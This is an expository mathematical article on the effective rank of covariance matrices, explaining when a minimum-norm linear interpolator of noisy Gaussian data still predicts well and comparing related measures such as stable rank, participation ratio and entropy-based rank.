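# Effective rank of a covariance matrix and when interpolating noisy Gaussian data is harmless

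## How can a model fit noisy data exactly and still predict well?

The effective rank of a covariance matrix measures how many directions the variance is spread over. Ordinary rank counts every direction with any variance, so a matrix with one eigenvalue equal to 1 and a thousand eigenvalues equal to one millionth has rank 1,001. Its effective rank is close to 1, because nearly all of its variance lies in a single direction. In *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) used two versions of effective rank to work out when a linear model can fit noisy training data exactly and still predict new data almost as well as the best linear model. They called this benign overfitting. Some later authors avoid that name. In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, for example, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) write "benign interpolation" because, they argue,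 "overfitting" already implies bad prediction.

### The regression model

Linear regression predicts a number $y$ from $p$ features, collected in a vector $x$, by a weighted sum $x^\top\theta$. Suppose that the truth has the same form, plus noise:

$$y = x^\top\theta^\ast + \varepsilon .$$

Here $\theta^\ast$ is the best vector of weights, and the noise $\varepsilon$ has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$ for every $x$. Nobody can predict the noise in a new sample, so no predictor can have an expected squared error below $\sigma^2$. The analyst has to estimate $\theta^\ast$ from $n$ samples. Introductory courses assume that $n$ is much larger than $p$, but in the problems that matter here, $p$ is larger than $n$, often by a factor of a hundred or more.

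The features $x$ have mean zero and covariance matrix $\Sigma = \mathbb{E}[xx^\top]$, which determines their variance in every direction. $\Sigma$ is also called the covariance operator, because the theory allows infinitely many features. It has perpendicular eigenvectors $v_1, v_2, \dots$, and the eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ is the variance of $x$ along $v_i$. By convention, the eigenvalues run from largest to smallest. Their sum, the trace of $\Sigma$, is the total variance.

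If the features are Gaussian, these eigenvalues and eigenvectors fix their distribution completely. To draw a sample, one draws independent standard normal numbers $z_1, \dots, z_p$, multiplies each $z_i$ by $\sqrt{\lambda_i}$, and lays the result along $v_i$:

$$x = \sum_i \sqrt{\lambda_i}\, z_i\, v_i .$$

Seen along the eigenvectors, then, Gaussian features are just independent normal coordinates with unequal spreads.

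Take $n = 200$ samples and $p = 20{,}005$ features, with five eigenvalues equal to 1 and the other 20,000 equal to 0.0005. A typical input has five coordinates of size about 1 and 20,000 of size about 0.022. The small coordinates have a total variance of 10, twice that of the five large ones, even though each looks negligible on its own.

### Fitting the data exactly

Let the $n$ training inputs be the rows of a matrix $X$, and let $\mathbf{y}$ be the vector of the $n$ observed responses. A weight vector $\theta$ interpolates the data if $X\theta = \mathbf{y}$, which means that it reproduces every training response exactly, including the noise. In the example, this is a system of 200 equations in 20,005 unknowns, and its solutions form a flat space of 19,805 dimensions. They all fit the sample equally well, but their predictions at new inputs can differ by any amount, because adding a vector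 of any length perpendicular to all 200 training inputs to a solution keeps the training error at zero.

The minimum-norm interpolator is the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm. It has no component perpendicular to the training inputs, since removing such a component would shorten the vector and leave the fit unchanged. It is therefore a combination of the training inputs, $\hat\theta = X^\top a$ for some vector $a$. Putting this into $X\theta = \mathbf{y}$ gives $XX^\top a = \mathbf{y}$, and so

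$$\hat\theta = X^\top (XX^\top)^{-1}\mathbf{y} .$$

The entries of the Gram matrix $XX^\top$ are the inner products between pairs of training inputs. In the example, this matrix is only 200 by 200.

The formula matters because gradient descent, the basic algorithm for training models, reaches the same vector when it starts from zero. Each step adds a combination of the training inputs to the weights, so the weights stay in the span of those inputs. With a small enough step size, they converge to an exact fit. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019) give a short proof in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* that the span contains only one exact fit, the minimum-norm interpolator.

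### Excess risk, bias and variance

The excess risk of an estimate $\hat\theta$ is its expected squared error on a new sample, minus the error that $\theta^\ast$ would make. In the linear model it has a simple form:

$$R(\hat\theta) = (\hat\theta-\theta^\ast)^\top\Sigma\,(\hat\theta-\theta^\ast) = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(\hat\theta_i-\theta^\ast_i)^2 ,$$

where the subscript $i$ marks the component along $v_i$. A mistake in the weights costs more or less depending on its direction. In the example, a mistake along one of the 20,000 low-variance directions is 2,000 times cheaper than a mistake of the same size along one of the top five. Overfitting is benign if the model fits the noisy sample exactly and the excess risk nevertheless goes to zero as the sample grows.

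Two different things can go wrong, and substituting $\mathbf{y} = X\theta^\ast + \boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$ into the formula for $\hat\theta$ separates them:

$$\hat\theta - \theta^\ast = -(I-P)\,\theta^\ast + X^\top(XX^\top)^{-1}\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}, \qquad P = X^\top(XX^\top)^{-1}X .$$

The matrix $P$ projects a vector onto the span of the training inputs. When one averages the excess risk over the noise, the cross term vanishes, because the noise has mean zero. If the noise terms are also independent of one another, two pieces remain:

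$$\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon} R(\hat\theta) = \underbrace{\theta^{\ast\top}(I-P)\,\Sigma\,(I-P)\,\theta^\ast}_{\text{bias}} + \underbrace{\sigma^2\,\mathrm{tr}\left[(XX^\top)^{-1}X\Sigma X^\top(XX^\top)^{-1}\right]}_{\text{variance}} .$$

The bias is the error in recovering the signal, and it would exist even without noise. Two hundred inputs give information about $\theta^\ast$ only within the 200-dimensional space they span, and the minimum-norm rule sets the estimate's component orthogonal to that space to zero. The variance is the error caused by fitting the noise, and it does not depend on $\theta^\ast$.

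Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, calculated the bias and variance exactly for Gaussian features whose eigenvalues all equal 1. The bias averages $\lVert\theta^\ast\rVert^2(1-n/p)$, since a random $n$-dimensional space captures, on average, a fraction $n/p$ of the squared length of a fixed vector. The variance averages $\sigma^2 n/(p-n-1)$, provided that $p$ is at least $n+2$. With 200 samples and 20,005 equal eigenvalues, the fitted noise adds only about $0.010\sigma^2$ to the error, but the bias is 99 per cent of $\lVert\theta^\ast\rVert^2$, so the model predicts hardly better than one that always answers zero. *Harmless interpolation of noisy data in regression* (2019) describes the signal as "bleeding out" across too many features. Good prediction therefore requires directions in which the signal stands out, as well as low variance.

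### How the question arose

Statisticians long considered it a mistake to fit noisy data exactly. Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman wrote in their standard textbook that a model with zero training error "will typically generalize poorly", a line quoted in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018).

Classical learning theory supported this advice. It bounds the gap between a model's error on the training data and its error on new data by limiting the capacity of the model class, roughly its ability to fit arbitrary labels. Such bounds cannot help with an interpolator of noisy data, because its training error is zero and its error on new data is at least $\sigma^2$, so the gap is at least $\sigma^2$ for any number of samples. Sterkenburg and colleagues give the same argument for classification. They also point out that nothing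 here contradicts the classical theorems, which guarantee good performance for simple model classes but leave open how other classes perform.

Around 2017, experiments made the textbook warning hard to defend as a general rule. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. One network with 1,649,402 parameters fitted all the training labels and still classified 85.75 per cent of the test images correctly, without data augmentation or a penalty on large weights. When they replaced the labels with random ones, the same type of network again fitted them perfectly, but its test accuracy dropped to 9.78 per cent, about the same as guessing.

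The runs most relevant to noise are those in which Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels. The networks again fitted every training label, including the wrong ones, but test error rose gradually with the share of random labels. The networks had evidently learned the remaining signal while memorising the rest. The noise was not harmless, but it reduced accuracy far less than the textbook warning would suggest.

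The effect also occurs without a deep network. Belkin, Ma and Mandal (2018), in *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning*, found it in kernel machines, which amount to linear regression on a very large or infinite set of features computed from the input. On six real datasets and two synthetic ones, kernel machines that fitted the training data exactly or nearly so predicted well, and their accuracy stayed close to the best possible even after the researchers added a lot of label noise. That made linear regression a sensible place to look for an explanation. Bartlett and colleagues trace the theorists' interest to a programme at the Simons Institute in the spring of 2017.

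In a related pattern called double descent, test error often falls as a model gains parameters, rises to a peak near the point where the model can only just fit the data, and then falls again. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) lists precursors going back to 1989, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cautions that the curve does not mean that larger models always predict better.

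### Why the number of parameters cannot be the answer

Having many parameters is not enough to make fitting noise harmless, though double descent might suggest that it is. Two Gaussian problems can have the same number of samples, the same number of parameters and the same total variance, yet interpolation is harmless in the example above and harmful in the other.

| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
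| Samples | 200 | 200 |
| Parameters | 20,005 | 20,005 |
| Total variance | 15 | 15 |
| Eigenvalues | 5 equal to 1; 20,000 equal to 0.0005 | 400 equal to 0.0375; 19,605 equal to 0 |
| Excess risk due to noise | about $0.033\sigma^2$ | about $1.005\sigma^2$ |

The figure for the harmful problem comes from the exact formula for equal eigenvalues. Directions without variance never appear in the data, so we replace $p$ with 400 and get $200/(400-200-1)$ times $\sigma^2$. The result doesn't depend on the shared size of the 400 eigenvalues, because larger features need proportionally smaller weights. The harmless problem has unequal eigenvalues, so that formula does not apply. Hastie and colleagues derived an approximation that works for any list of eigenvalues and requires solving one equation numerically. It gives $0.033\sigma^2$.

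Fitted noise raises the unavoidable error by about 3 per cent in one problem and doubles it in the other. Even if the whole signal lay in the five high-variance directions, and an analyst knew this and ran ordinary least squares on those five alone, the noise would still add almost 3 per cent. The formula of Belkin and colleagues for fewer features than samples puts the added error at $5/(200-5-1)$ times $\sigma^2$, or about $0.026\sigma^2$.

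The figure for the harmful case barely changes if each of the 19,605 idle directions has a variance of one billionth instead of zero. All 20,005 parameters then affect the predictions, so the result does not depend on counting parameters that do nothing. A small parameter count can also mislead. Sterkenburg and colleagues give the example of the sine curves $\sin(\alpha x)$, which have a single parameter but unlimited capacity in the classical sense.

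The minimum-norm rule does not explain the difference either, since it applies to both problems. The size of the norm is a poor guide to how well a model predicts. Zhang and colleagues fitted a minimum-norm model to images of handwritten digits and found that a preprocessing step halved the test error, from 1.2 to 0.6 per cent, but raised the norm from about 220 to 390.

The two problems differ in their eigenvalues. Bartlett (2022), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear and Nonlinear Settings*, explains the intuition that the eigenvalues determine both how the noise spreads over the estimated weights and how much errors in those weights hurt prediction. The harmless problem has 20,000 directions, a hundred times the sample size, in which errors hurt prediction very little. The harmful one has only 400 directions with non-negligible variance, and errors hurt prediction equally in all of them. Bartlett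 and colleagues turned this intuition into the precise claim that, up to constant factors, two effective ranks of the covariance, computed without its largest eigenvalues and compared with the sample size, determine whether fitting the noise does harm.

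## What is effective rank, and why are there several versions?

The two effective ranks that Bartlett and colleagues use are both ratios of sums of eigenvalues:

$$r_0(\Sigma) = \frac{\sum_i \lambda_i}{\lambda_1}, \qquad R_0(\Sigma) = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2} .$$

The smaller one, $r_0$, is the number of directions, each with variance $\lambda_1$, needed to make up the total variance. To interpret $R_0$, let $p_i = \lambda_i / \sum_j \lambda_j$ be the share of the variance along $v_i$. If we pick two directions independently, choosing direction $i$ with probability $p_i$, they coincide with probability $\sum_i p_i^2 = 1/R_0$. With $m$ equally likely directions, that probability would be $1/m$, so $R_0$ is the number of equally likely directions that would give the same probability.

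If $m$ eigenvalues equal some number $\lambda$ and the rest are zero, then $r_0 = m\lambda/\lambda = m$ and $R_0 = (m\lambda)^2/(m\lambda^2) = m$. Both equal the ordinary rank, which is $p$ for the $p$ by $p$ identity matrix. When the nonzero eigenvalues differ, both are smaller than the rank. For 10,000 eigenvalues with $\lambda_i = 1/i$, the sum is 9.79 and the sum of squares is 1.645, so $r_0$ is about 9.8 and $R_0$ is about 58. In the example with five eigenvalues equal to 1 and 20,000 equal to 0.0005, the matrix has rank 20,005. The sum is 15 and the sum of squares is 5.005, so $r_0 = 15$ and $R_0 = 225/5.005$, or about 45.

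The definitions also work for infinitely many features if the total variance is finite. The rank may then be infinite, but $r_0$ and $R_0$ are still finite.

### Leaving out the largest eigenvalues

Nobody could guess from the numbers 15 and 45 that the example has 20,000 directions of equally low variance. The five large eigenvalues hide them. They fix the denominator of $r_0$ at 1, and they contribute 5 of the 5.005 in the denominator of $R_0$. Bartlett and colleagues therefore leave out the $k$ largest eigenvalues and compute the same two ratios from the rest:

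$$r_k = \frac{\lambda_{k+1} + \lambda_{k+2} + \cdots}{\lambda_{k+1}}, \qquad R_k = \frac{(\lambda_{k+1} + \lambda_{k+2} + \cdots)^2}{\lambda_{k+1}^2 + \lambda_{k+2}^2 + \cdots} .$$

The $k$ directions left out form the head, and the others form the tail. In the example, the tail effective ranks change as follows (rounded to whole numbers):

| Eigenvalues left out, $k$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
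| $r_k$ | 15 | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 20,000 |
| $R_k$ | 45 | 49 | 56 | 72 | 120 | 20,000 |

The definition of $r_k$ leads directly to a recursion that explains the jump:

$$r_{k+1} = \frac{\lambda_{k+1}}{\lambda_{k+2}}\,(r_k - 1) .$$

Removing the largest remaining eigenvalue lowers $r_k$ by exactly 1 if the next eigenvalue is equal to it. If the next one is smaller, the result is also multiplied by the ratio of the two. Here $r_4 = 11$ and the fifth eigenvalue is 2,000 times the sixth, so $r_5 = 2{,}000 \times (11 - 1) = 20{,}000$.

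Bartlett and colleagues place the cut at the split index $k^\ast$, the smallest $k$ for which $r_k$ is at least $bn$. The constant $b$ is greater than 1, but their theorem does not specify its value. In the example, with $n = 200$ samples, $k^\ast = 5$ for every $b$ up to 100, so the value hardly matters.

A cut helps only if the spectrum has a long, fairly flat tail. In the harmful problem with 400 equal eigenvalues and 200 samples, $r_k = R_k = 400 - k$, so no cut leaves a tail with effective rank above twice the sample size. If the eigenvalues halve at every step forever, $r_k = 2$ and $R_k = 3$ for every $k$, so cutting changes neither effective rank.

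A single effective rank omits most of the information in the spectrum. The whole sequence $r_0, r_1, r_2, \dots$ determines the spectrum up to overall scale, because the recursion gives the ratio of each eigenvalue to the next.

### How the two ranks limit each other

Write $S$ for the sum of the tail eigenvalues and $Q$ for the sum of their squares, so that $r_k = S/\lambda_{k+1}$ and $R_k = S^2/Q$. The following inequalities hold for any spectrum:

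$$1 \le r_k \le R_k \le r_k^2 .$$

- $S$ includes $\lambda_{k+1}$, so $r_k \ge 1$.
- No tail eigenvalue exceeds $\lambda_{k+1}$, so $Q \le \lambda_{k+1} S$. Dividing $S^2$ by both sides gives $R_k \ge S/\lambda_{k+1} = r_k$.
- $Q$ includes $\lambda_{k+1}^2$, so $R_k \le S^2/\lambda_{k+1}^2 = r_k^2$.

The equalities $r_k = 1$ and $R_k = r_k^2$ each hold exactly when the tail has a single nonzero eigenvalue. The two ranks are equal exactly when all nonzero tail eigenvalues are equal. Other spectra can also bring $R_k$ close to $r_k^2$. With one eigenvalue equal to 1 and a million equal to 0.0001, $r_0$ is 101 and $R_0$ is about 10,100, while $r_0^2 = 10{,}201$. They are close because the large eigenvalue supplies 99 per cent of the sum of squares, though it supplies only 1 per cent of the total variance.

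Bartlett and colleagues also give an exact relation, $r_k(\Sigma)^2 = r_k(\Sigma^2)\,R_k(\Sigma)$, where $\Sigma^2$ has the eigenvalues $\lambda_i^2$. At the split index, where $r_k$ is at least $bn$, the inequalities imply that $R_k$ is at least $bn$ too. But $R_k$ can be much larger, so $r_k$ alone does not determine the size of the noise term in the error bound.

Neither rank can exceed the number of nonzero eigenvalues in the tail. For $R_k$ this is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and $r_k$ is never larger than $R_k$. One can therefore write each of them as the ordinary rank times a measure of evenness. For $r_0$ the evenness is the average nonzero eigenvalue divided by the largest. For $R_0$, if the nonzero eigenvalues have mean $\mu$ and variance $s^2$,

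$$R_0 = \frac{\text{rank}}{1 + s^2/\mu^2} ,$$

a form that also appears in *Differential Functionalism* (2026). In the example, the variance of the eigenvalues is about 444 times their squared mean, which turns a rank of 20,005 into an effective rank of 45.

### Related measures

Researchers in several fields have needed a softer version of rank. They arrived at different formulas because their calculations produced different sums.

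**Stable rank** comes from work on large matrices of data. In *Sampling from large matrices*, Rudelson and Vershynin showed how to approximate a matrix $A$ from a random sample of its rows. The number of rows needed is of order $r \log r$, where $r$ is the stable rank of $A$, defined as the sum of its squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. Singular values are the factors by which a matrix stretches its principal directions. The square root of $\Sigma$ has singular values $\sqrt{\lambda_i}$, so its stable rank is $r_0(\Sigma)$, which is 15 in the example. The stable rank of $\Sigma$ itself is $\sum_i \lambda_i^2/\lambda_1^2 = r_0(\Sigma^2)$, which is 5.005 in the example.

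**Intrinsic dimension** is $r_0$ under another name. *An Introduction to Matrix Concentration Inequalities* (2015) uses it to replace the full dimension in probability bounds for random matrices, and a short argument explains why this particular ratio turns up. Let $\varphi$ be a convex function with $\varphi(0) = 0$. Between 0 and $\lambda_1$ its graph lies below the straight line joining the endpoints, so $\varphi(\lambda_i) \le (\lambda_i/\lambda_1)\,\varphi(\lambda_1)$. Summing over $i$ gives

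$$\sum_i \varphi(\lambda_i) \le r_0(\Sigma)\,\varphi(\lambda_1) .$$

A cruder bound would use the number of dimensions instead of $r_0$. With $\varphi(t) = t^2$, the inequality becomes $r_0(\Sigma^2) \le r_0(\Sigma)$, so the stable rank of a covariance matrix never exceeds its intrinsic dimension.

**The p-stable rank** covers both. Ipsen and Saibaba (2024), in *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices*, define it as

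$$\mathrm{sr}_p(A) = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^p}{\sigma_1^p} ,$$

where $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ are the singular values of $A$. (The exponent $p$ has nothing to do with the number of features.) Setting $p = 2$ gives the stable rank, and $p = 1$ gives the intrinsic dimension of a covariance matrix. As $p$ rises, the p-stable rank falls or stays the same. For the example's $\Sigma$ it is 20,005 at $p = 0$, where it counts the nonzero eigenvalues, then 15 at $p = 1$ and 5.005 at $p = 2$. $R_0$ does not belong to this family, but it is a ratio of two members, $\mathrm{sr}_1(\Sigma)^2/\mathrm{sr}_2(\Sigma)$.

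**The participation ratio** equals $R_0$. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) traces it to Bell and Dean in 1970. Physicists use its reciprocal to distinguish a quantum state that spreads across a material from one that sits on a few sites, according to *Differential Functionalism*. Neuroscientists use the ratio to measure the dimension of the activity in a population of neurons. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) describes it as a softer lower bound on the rank. If $m$ eigenvalues are equal and one of them shrinks towards zero, the participation ratio falls gradually from $m$ to $m - 1$, while the rank stays at $m$ until that eigenvalue reaches zero.

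**The entropy version** is the exponential of the Shannon entropy of the singular values. Roy and Vetterli (2007), in *The Effective Rank*, wanted a smooth quantity that a computer could minimise in place of the rank, which jumps between whole numbers. They divided the singular values by their sum to get shares $p_i$ and defined

$$\mathrm{erank}(A) = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big) .$$

For a covariance matrix, the singular values are the eigenvalues, so these are the same shares of variance as before. Roy and Vetterli connected their measure to a compression theorem of Campbell's. Given $N$ independent random vectors with $M$ coordinates each, there are $M^N$ products that use one coordinate from each vector. For large $N$, roughly $\mathrm{erank}^N$ well-chosen products are enough to approximate the whole collection, so on average each vector has about $\mathrm{erank}$ coordinates that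 matter.

The entropy version, $R_0$ and $r_0$ all lie on one scale, which Jha and Reagen (2026), in *Same Architecture, Different Capacity*, use to study language models:

$$\Big(\sum_i p_i^\alpha\Big)^{1/(1-\alpha)} .$$

The expression comes from Rényi's generalisation of entropy. Its limit as $\alpha$ approaches 1 is the entropy version, and $\alpha = 2$ gives $R_0$. As $\alpha$ grows without limit, the expression approaches $1/p_1 = r_0$, a correspondence that *An Isotropy-Preserving Spectral Cap for Muon* (2026) spells out for the stable rank of a weight matrix. Larger values of $\alpha$ give more weight to the dominant directions and never increase the result. It follows that

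$$r_0 \le R_0 \le \mathrm{erank} \le \text{rank} .$$

| Eigenvalues | Rank | Entropy version | $R_0$ | $r_0$ | $r_0(\Sigma^2)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 equal to 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| $1/i$ for $i$ up to 10,000 | 10,000 | 740 | 58 | 9.8 | 1.6 |
| 5 equal to 1; 20,000 equal to 0.0005 | 20,005 | 2,381 | 45 | 15 | 5.0 |
| The 20,000 small ones alone | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |

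The measures give the same value when the spectrum is flat but differ widely when it is uneven. In the example, the entropy version comes closest to counting the 20,000 small directions. The theory of benign overfitting doesn't use it, because the proof by Bartlett and colleagues contains sums of eigenvalues and sums of their squares, which combine into $r_k$ and $R_k$.

**A version for other norms** comes from Koltchinskii and Lounici (2014), in *Concentration Inequalities and Moment Bounds for Sample Covariance Operators*. For a Gaussian vector $X$ with mean zero they define

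$$\mathbf{r}(\Sigma) = \frac{(\mathbb{E}\lVert X\rVert)^2}{\lVert\Sigma\rVert} ,$$

where $\lVert\Sigma\rVert$ is the operator norm, equal to $\lambda_1$ in the Euclidean case. They needed a definition that also works when length is not Euclidean and the trace no longer gives the average squared length. With Euclidean length, $\mathbb{E}\lVert X\rVert^2$ is the trace, so the only difference from $r_0$ is that they average the length first and square afterwards. This can only lower the result, and never by much. The square root is a concave function, so

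$$\lVert X\rVert = \sqrt{\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma}\,\Big(\sum_i p_i z_i^2\Big)^{1/2} \ge \sqrt{\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma}\,\sum_i p_i \lvert z_i\rvert .$$

Each $\lvert z_i\rvert$ has mean $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, so Koltchinskii and Lounici's version is at least $2/\pi$ (about 64 per cent) of $r_0$ and at most $r_0$. In the example it is about 14.8 instead of 15.

### One name for different quantities

Readers have to check which formula a paper means by "effective rank". In research on covariance estimation, the term usually means $r_0$. *Differential Functionalism* uses it for the participation ratio, and *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* uses it for the entropy version. *High-dimensional Contextual Bandit Problem without Sparsity* (2023) follows Bartlett and colleagues in using it for both $r_k$ and $R_k$, but calls its split index the "coherent rank". *Covariance Kernels on Unordered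 Pair Spaces* (2026) avoids the ambiguity by reporting $r_0$, the entropy version and the exact rank side by side.

"Numerical rank" is ambiguous too. Rudelson and Vershynin used it to mean the stable rank, but in numerical computing it usually means the number of singular values above a small tolerance.

The result also depends on which matrix the formula is applied to. *Transformer Geometry Observatory TGO-I* (2026) applies the stable-rank formula to a covariance matrix, which gives $r_0(\Sigma^2)$ rather than $r_0(\Sigma)$. The entropy version can cause similar confusion because Roy and Vetterli's shares use singular values, whereas the participation ratio of a data matrix uses squared singular values. *MLoRA* (2026) points out this mismatch. In the example, the entropy version is 2,381 for $\Sigma$ and about 19,400 for its square root.

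The choice of version can also change an empirical conclusion. Jha and Reagen trained small language models with feed-forward layers of different widths and measured how many directions the layers' activity used. With the common training algorithm AdamW, the entropy version grew as the 0.66 power of the width and the participation ratio as the 0.29 power, so doubling the width raised them by about 58 and 22 per cent respectively. Most of the added directions carried little variance. With a newer algorithm, Muon, the participation ratio grew as the 0.82 power, much closer to proportional growth.

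### Where effective rank behaves unlike rank

Ordinary rank cannot fall when one adds a positive semidefinite matrix, meaning a symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues. Ipsen and Saibaba show that intrinsic dimension can. A 3 by 3 case of their construction is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & & \\ & 1 & \\ & & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 10 & & \\ & 0 & \\ & & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & & \\ & 1 & \\ & & 1 \end{pmatrix} .$$

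The rank rises from 2 to 3, but $r_0$ falls from 2 to 1.2 and $R_0$ from 2 to about 1.4. As the 10 grows, both approach 1. Deleting the first row and column of the matrix on the right leaves the 2 by 2 identity, for which $r_0 = R_0 = 2$, so a submatrix can have a higher effective rank than the whole matrix. Adding one high-variance feature to a dataset can therefore lower its effective rank. In the running example, the five large eigenvalues lower $r_0$ from 20,000 to 15.

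Some rules of ordinary rank survive. For positive semidefinite $A$ and $B$, Ipsen and Saibaba prove that $r_0(A+B) \le r_0(A) + r_0(B)$. The traces add, and the largest eigenvalue of the sum is at least as large as that of either matrix. Roy and Vetterli prove the same rule for the entropy version. It holds for $R_0$ as well. Write $a$ and $b$ for the two traces, and $x$ and $y$ for the two sums of squared eigenvalues. The corresponding sum for $A+B$ is at least $x + y$, and so

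$$R_0(A+B) \le \frac{(a+b)^2}{x+y} \le \frac{a^2}{x} + \frac{b^2}{y} = R_0(A) + R_0(B) .$$

Effective rank has an advantage over rank when small eigenvalues are uncertain. Suppose the 19,605 idle directions of the harmful problem have a variance of one billionth instead of zero. The rank rises from 400 to 20,005, while $r_0$ only rises from 400 to 400.0005. A tail version can still change abruptly if the cut comes after the large eigenvalues. For example, $r_{400}$ is undefined when the idle variances are zero, because its denominator is zero, but it is 19,605 when they are one billionth.

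Effective rank also depends on the units of the features. Rotating the data or rescaling all features by the same factor changes none of the versions, but rescaling features separately can change them all. In the 3 by 3 example, dividing the first feature by $\sqrt{10}$ reduces its variance from 10 to 1, so the covariance becomes the identity and both effective ranks rise to 3. Ipsen and Saibaba show that an invertible change of coordinates can raise the intrinsic dimension to the rank or, if the rank is at least 2, bring it arbitrarily close to 1. This dependence is appropriate for regression because the minimum-norm interpolator also depends on the units. After a feature is divided by $\sqrt{10}$, its weight must be $\sqrt{10}$ times as large to have the same effect, so the minimum-norm rule makes less use of it.

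## What does effective rank say about the length of a Gaussian vector?

The minimum-norm interpolator depends on the inverse of the Gram matrix $XX^\top$, whose diagonal entries are the squared lengths of the training inputs and whose other entries are their inner products. For Gaussian inputs, the two effective ranks control both kinds of entry. $R_0$ determines how much the squared length typically varies between draws, and $r_0$ limits how often it is far above its average.

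### The mean and variance of the squared length

Since a Gaussian vector $x$ has coordinates $\sqrt{\lambda_i}\,g_i$ along the eigenvectors, with independent standard normal $g_i$, its squared length is a weighted sum:

$$\lVert x\rVert^2 = \sum_i \lambda_i g_i^2 .$$

Each $g_i^2$ has mean 1. The fourth moment of a standard normal number is 3, so $g_i^2$ has variance $3 - 1 = 2$. The terms are independent, so their variances add:

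$$\mathbb{E}\lVert x\rVert^2 = \sum_i\lambda_i = \mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma, \qquad \mathrm{Var}\,\lVert x\rVert^2 = 2\sum_i \lambda_i^2 = 2\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^2) .$$

Dividing the variance by the squared mean gives the relative variance,

$$\frac{2\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^2)}{(\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma)^2} = \frac{2}{R_0} .$$

With $m$ equal eigenvalues, the squared length has relative variance $2/m$. So $R_0$ is the number of equal eigenvalues that would give the same relative variance.

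In the running example, the squared length has mean 15 and standard deviation 3.16, or 21 per cent of the mean. Nearly all of this variation comes from the five large directions. The 20,000 small ones contribute 10 to the mean, but their contribution has a standard deviation of only 0.1, or 1 per cent of its mean. For 10,000 eigenvalues with $\lambda_i = 1/i$, the standard deviation of the squared length is about 19 per cent of the mean, compared with 1.4 per cent for 10,000 equal eigenvalues.

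The length itself, without the square, has a variance of at most $\lambda_1$, however many directions there are. Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, prove this with the Gaussian Poincaré inequality, which bounds the variance of a function of independent standard normal numbers by the average squared length of its gradient. Since $\mathbb{E}\lVert x\rVert^2 = \mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma$, it follows that

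$$\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma - \lambda_1 \le (\mathbb{E}\lVert x\rVert)^2 \le \mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma .$$

Dividing by $\lambda_1$ shows that Koltchinskii and Lounici's effective rank, which uses the average length, lies between $r_0 - 1$ and $r_0$. In the example, the lower bound $r_0 - 1$ guarantees an effective rank of at least 14, whereas $2r_0/\pi$ guarantees only 9.5.

### How likely is a large deviation?

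The variance alone gives weak guarantees about rare events. For instance, Chebyshev's inequality only guarantees that the chance of landing ten or more standard deviations from the mean is at most 1 in 100. Laurent and Massart (2000), in *Adaptive Estimation of a Quadratic Functional by Model Selection*, proved a much stronger bound for weighted sums of squared normal variables.

Let $Z = \lVert x\rVert^2 - \mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma$ be the excess over the mean. For any $u > 0$, Markov's inequality applied to $e^{uZ}$ gives

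$$\mathbb{P}(Z \ge s) \le e^{-us}\,\mathbb{E}\,e^{uZ} .$$

The last factor is the moment generating function of $Z$. For a single squared normal number, its logarithm has a simple upper bound when $0 < u < 1/2$:

$$\log \mathbb{E}\,e^{u(g^2-1)} = -u - \tfrac12\log(1-2u) = u^2 + \tfrac43u^3 + 2u^4 + \cdots \le \frac{u^2}{1-2u} .$$

The inequality holds because the right-hand side expands to $u^2 + 2u^3 + 4u^4 + \cdots$, which is at least as large term by term. In the weighted sum, $\lambda_i u$ takes the place of $u$, and independence lets the logarithms add. Replacing every $\lambda_i$ in the denominators by $\lambda_1$ then gives, for $0 < u < 1/(2\lambda_1)$,

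$$\log \mathbb{E}\,e^{uZ} \le \sum_i \frac{\lambda_i^2u^2}{1-2\lambda_i u} \le \frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^2)\,u^2}{1-2\lambda_1u} .$$

Only two features of the spectrum remain, the sum of squared eigenvalues and the largest eigenvalue. It remains to choose $u$. For a given $t > 0$, set

$$s = 2\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^2)\,t} + 2\lambda_1t, \qquad u = \frac{\sqrt t}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^2)} + 2\lambda_1\sqrt t} .$$

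Substituting these values makes the bound on $\mathbb{P}(Z \ge s)$ exactly $e^{-t}$. After division by the trace, the two features become the two effective ranks. With probability at least $1 - e^{-t}$,

$$\frac{\lVert x\rVert^2 - \mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma}{\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma} \le 2\sqrt{\frac{t}{R_0}} + \frac{2t}{r_0} .$$

If all $m$ eigenvalues are equal, the right-hand side is $2\sqrt{t/m} + 2t/m$, which is the bound for the chi-squared distribution with $m$ degrees of freedom. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) also notes this special case.

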